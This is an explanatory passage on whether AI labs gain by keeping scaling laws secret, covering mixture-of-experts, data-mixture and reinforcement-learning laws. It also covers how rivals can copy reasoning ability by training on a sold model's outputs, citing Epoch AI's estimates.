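A scaling law for mixture-of-experts models helps a lab choose how many parameters to build and how many to use for each token. It is a weak candidate for secrecy because a better rule for choosing these proportions would provide only part of the whole design's 2- to 3-fold saving. Developers also release such models with downloadable weights, which reveal both numbers. As with the 2022 rule, a lab might reasonably hold back a better rule until it had trained one model.

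Data-mixture laws predict how well a model will perform when trained on different proportions of web pages, code, books and other text. The best proportions depend on the quality of each collection, so a rival that learned a lab's proportions would still have to measure the best ones for its own data. A leak of the fitted law would therefore help a rival less than a leak of the 2022 rule. For most labs, the collections and the tools for improving them are more worth guarding than the law.

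Scaling laws for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks, come closest to being worth guarding. They can show how performance improves with more of this training and how much of the budget to spend on it. A rival would need a strong starting model, suitable tasks and a reliable way to grade the answers to repeat the measurements. Epoch AI argues that labs with little compute still have to build this infrastructure themselves. The main uncertainty is the size of the gain, because reinforcement learning can add new abilities as well as make training more efficient, and a single compute multiplier doesn't capture both.

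Keeping a reinforcement-learning scaling law secret wouldn't fully protect the lab's advantage once it sold access to the model, because rivals can train their own models on its answers. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 62.1% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, compared with R1's 71.5%. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that such copying can reduce the compute a rival needs several-fold. To keep the full advantage, the lab would have to restrict access to the model as well as the law, and would lose revenue.
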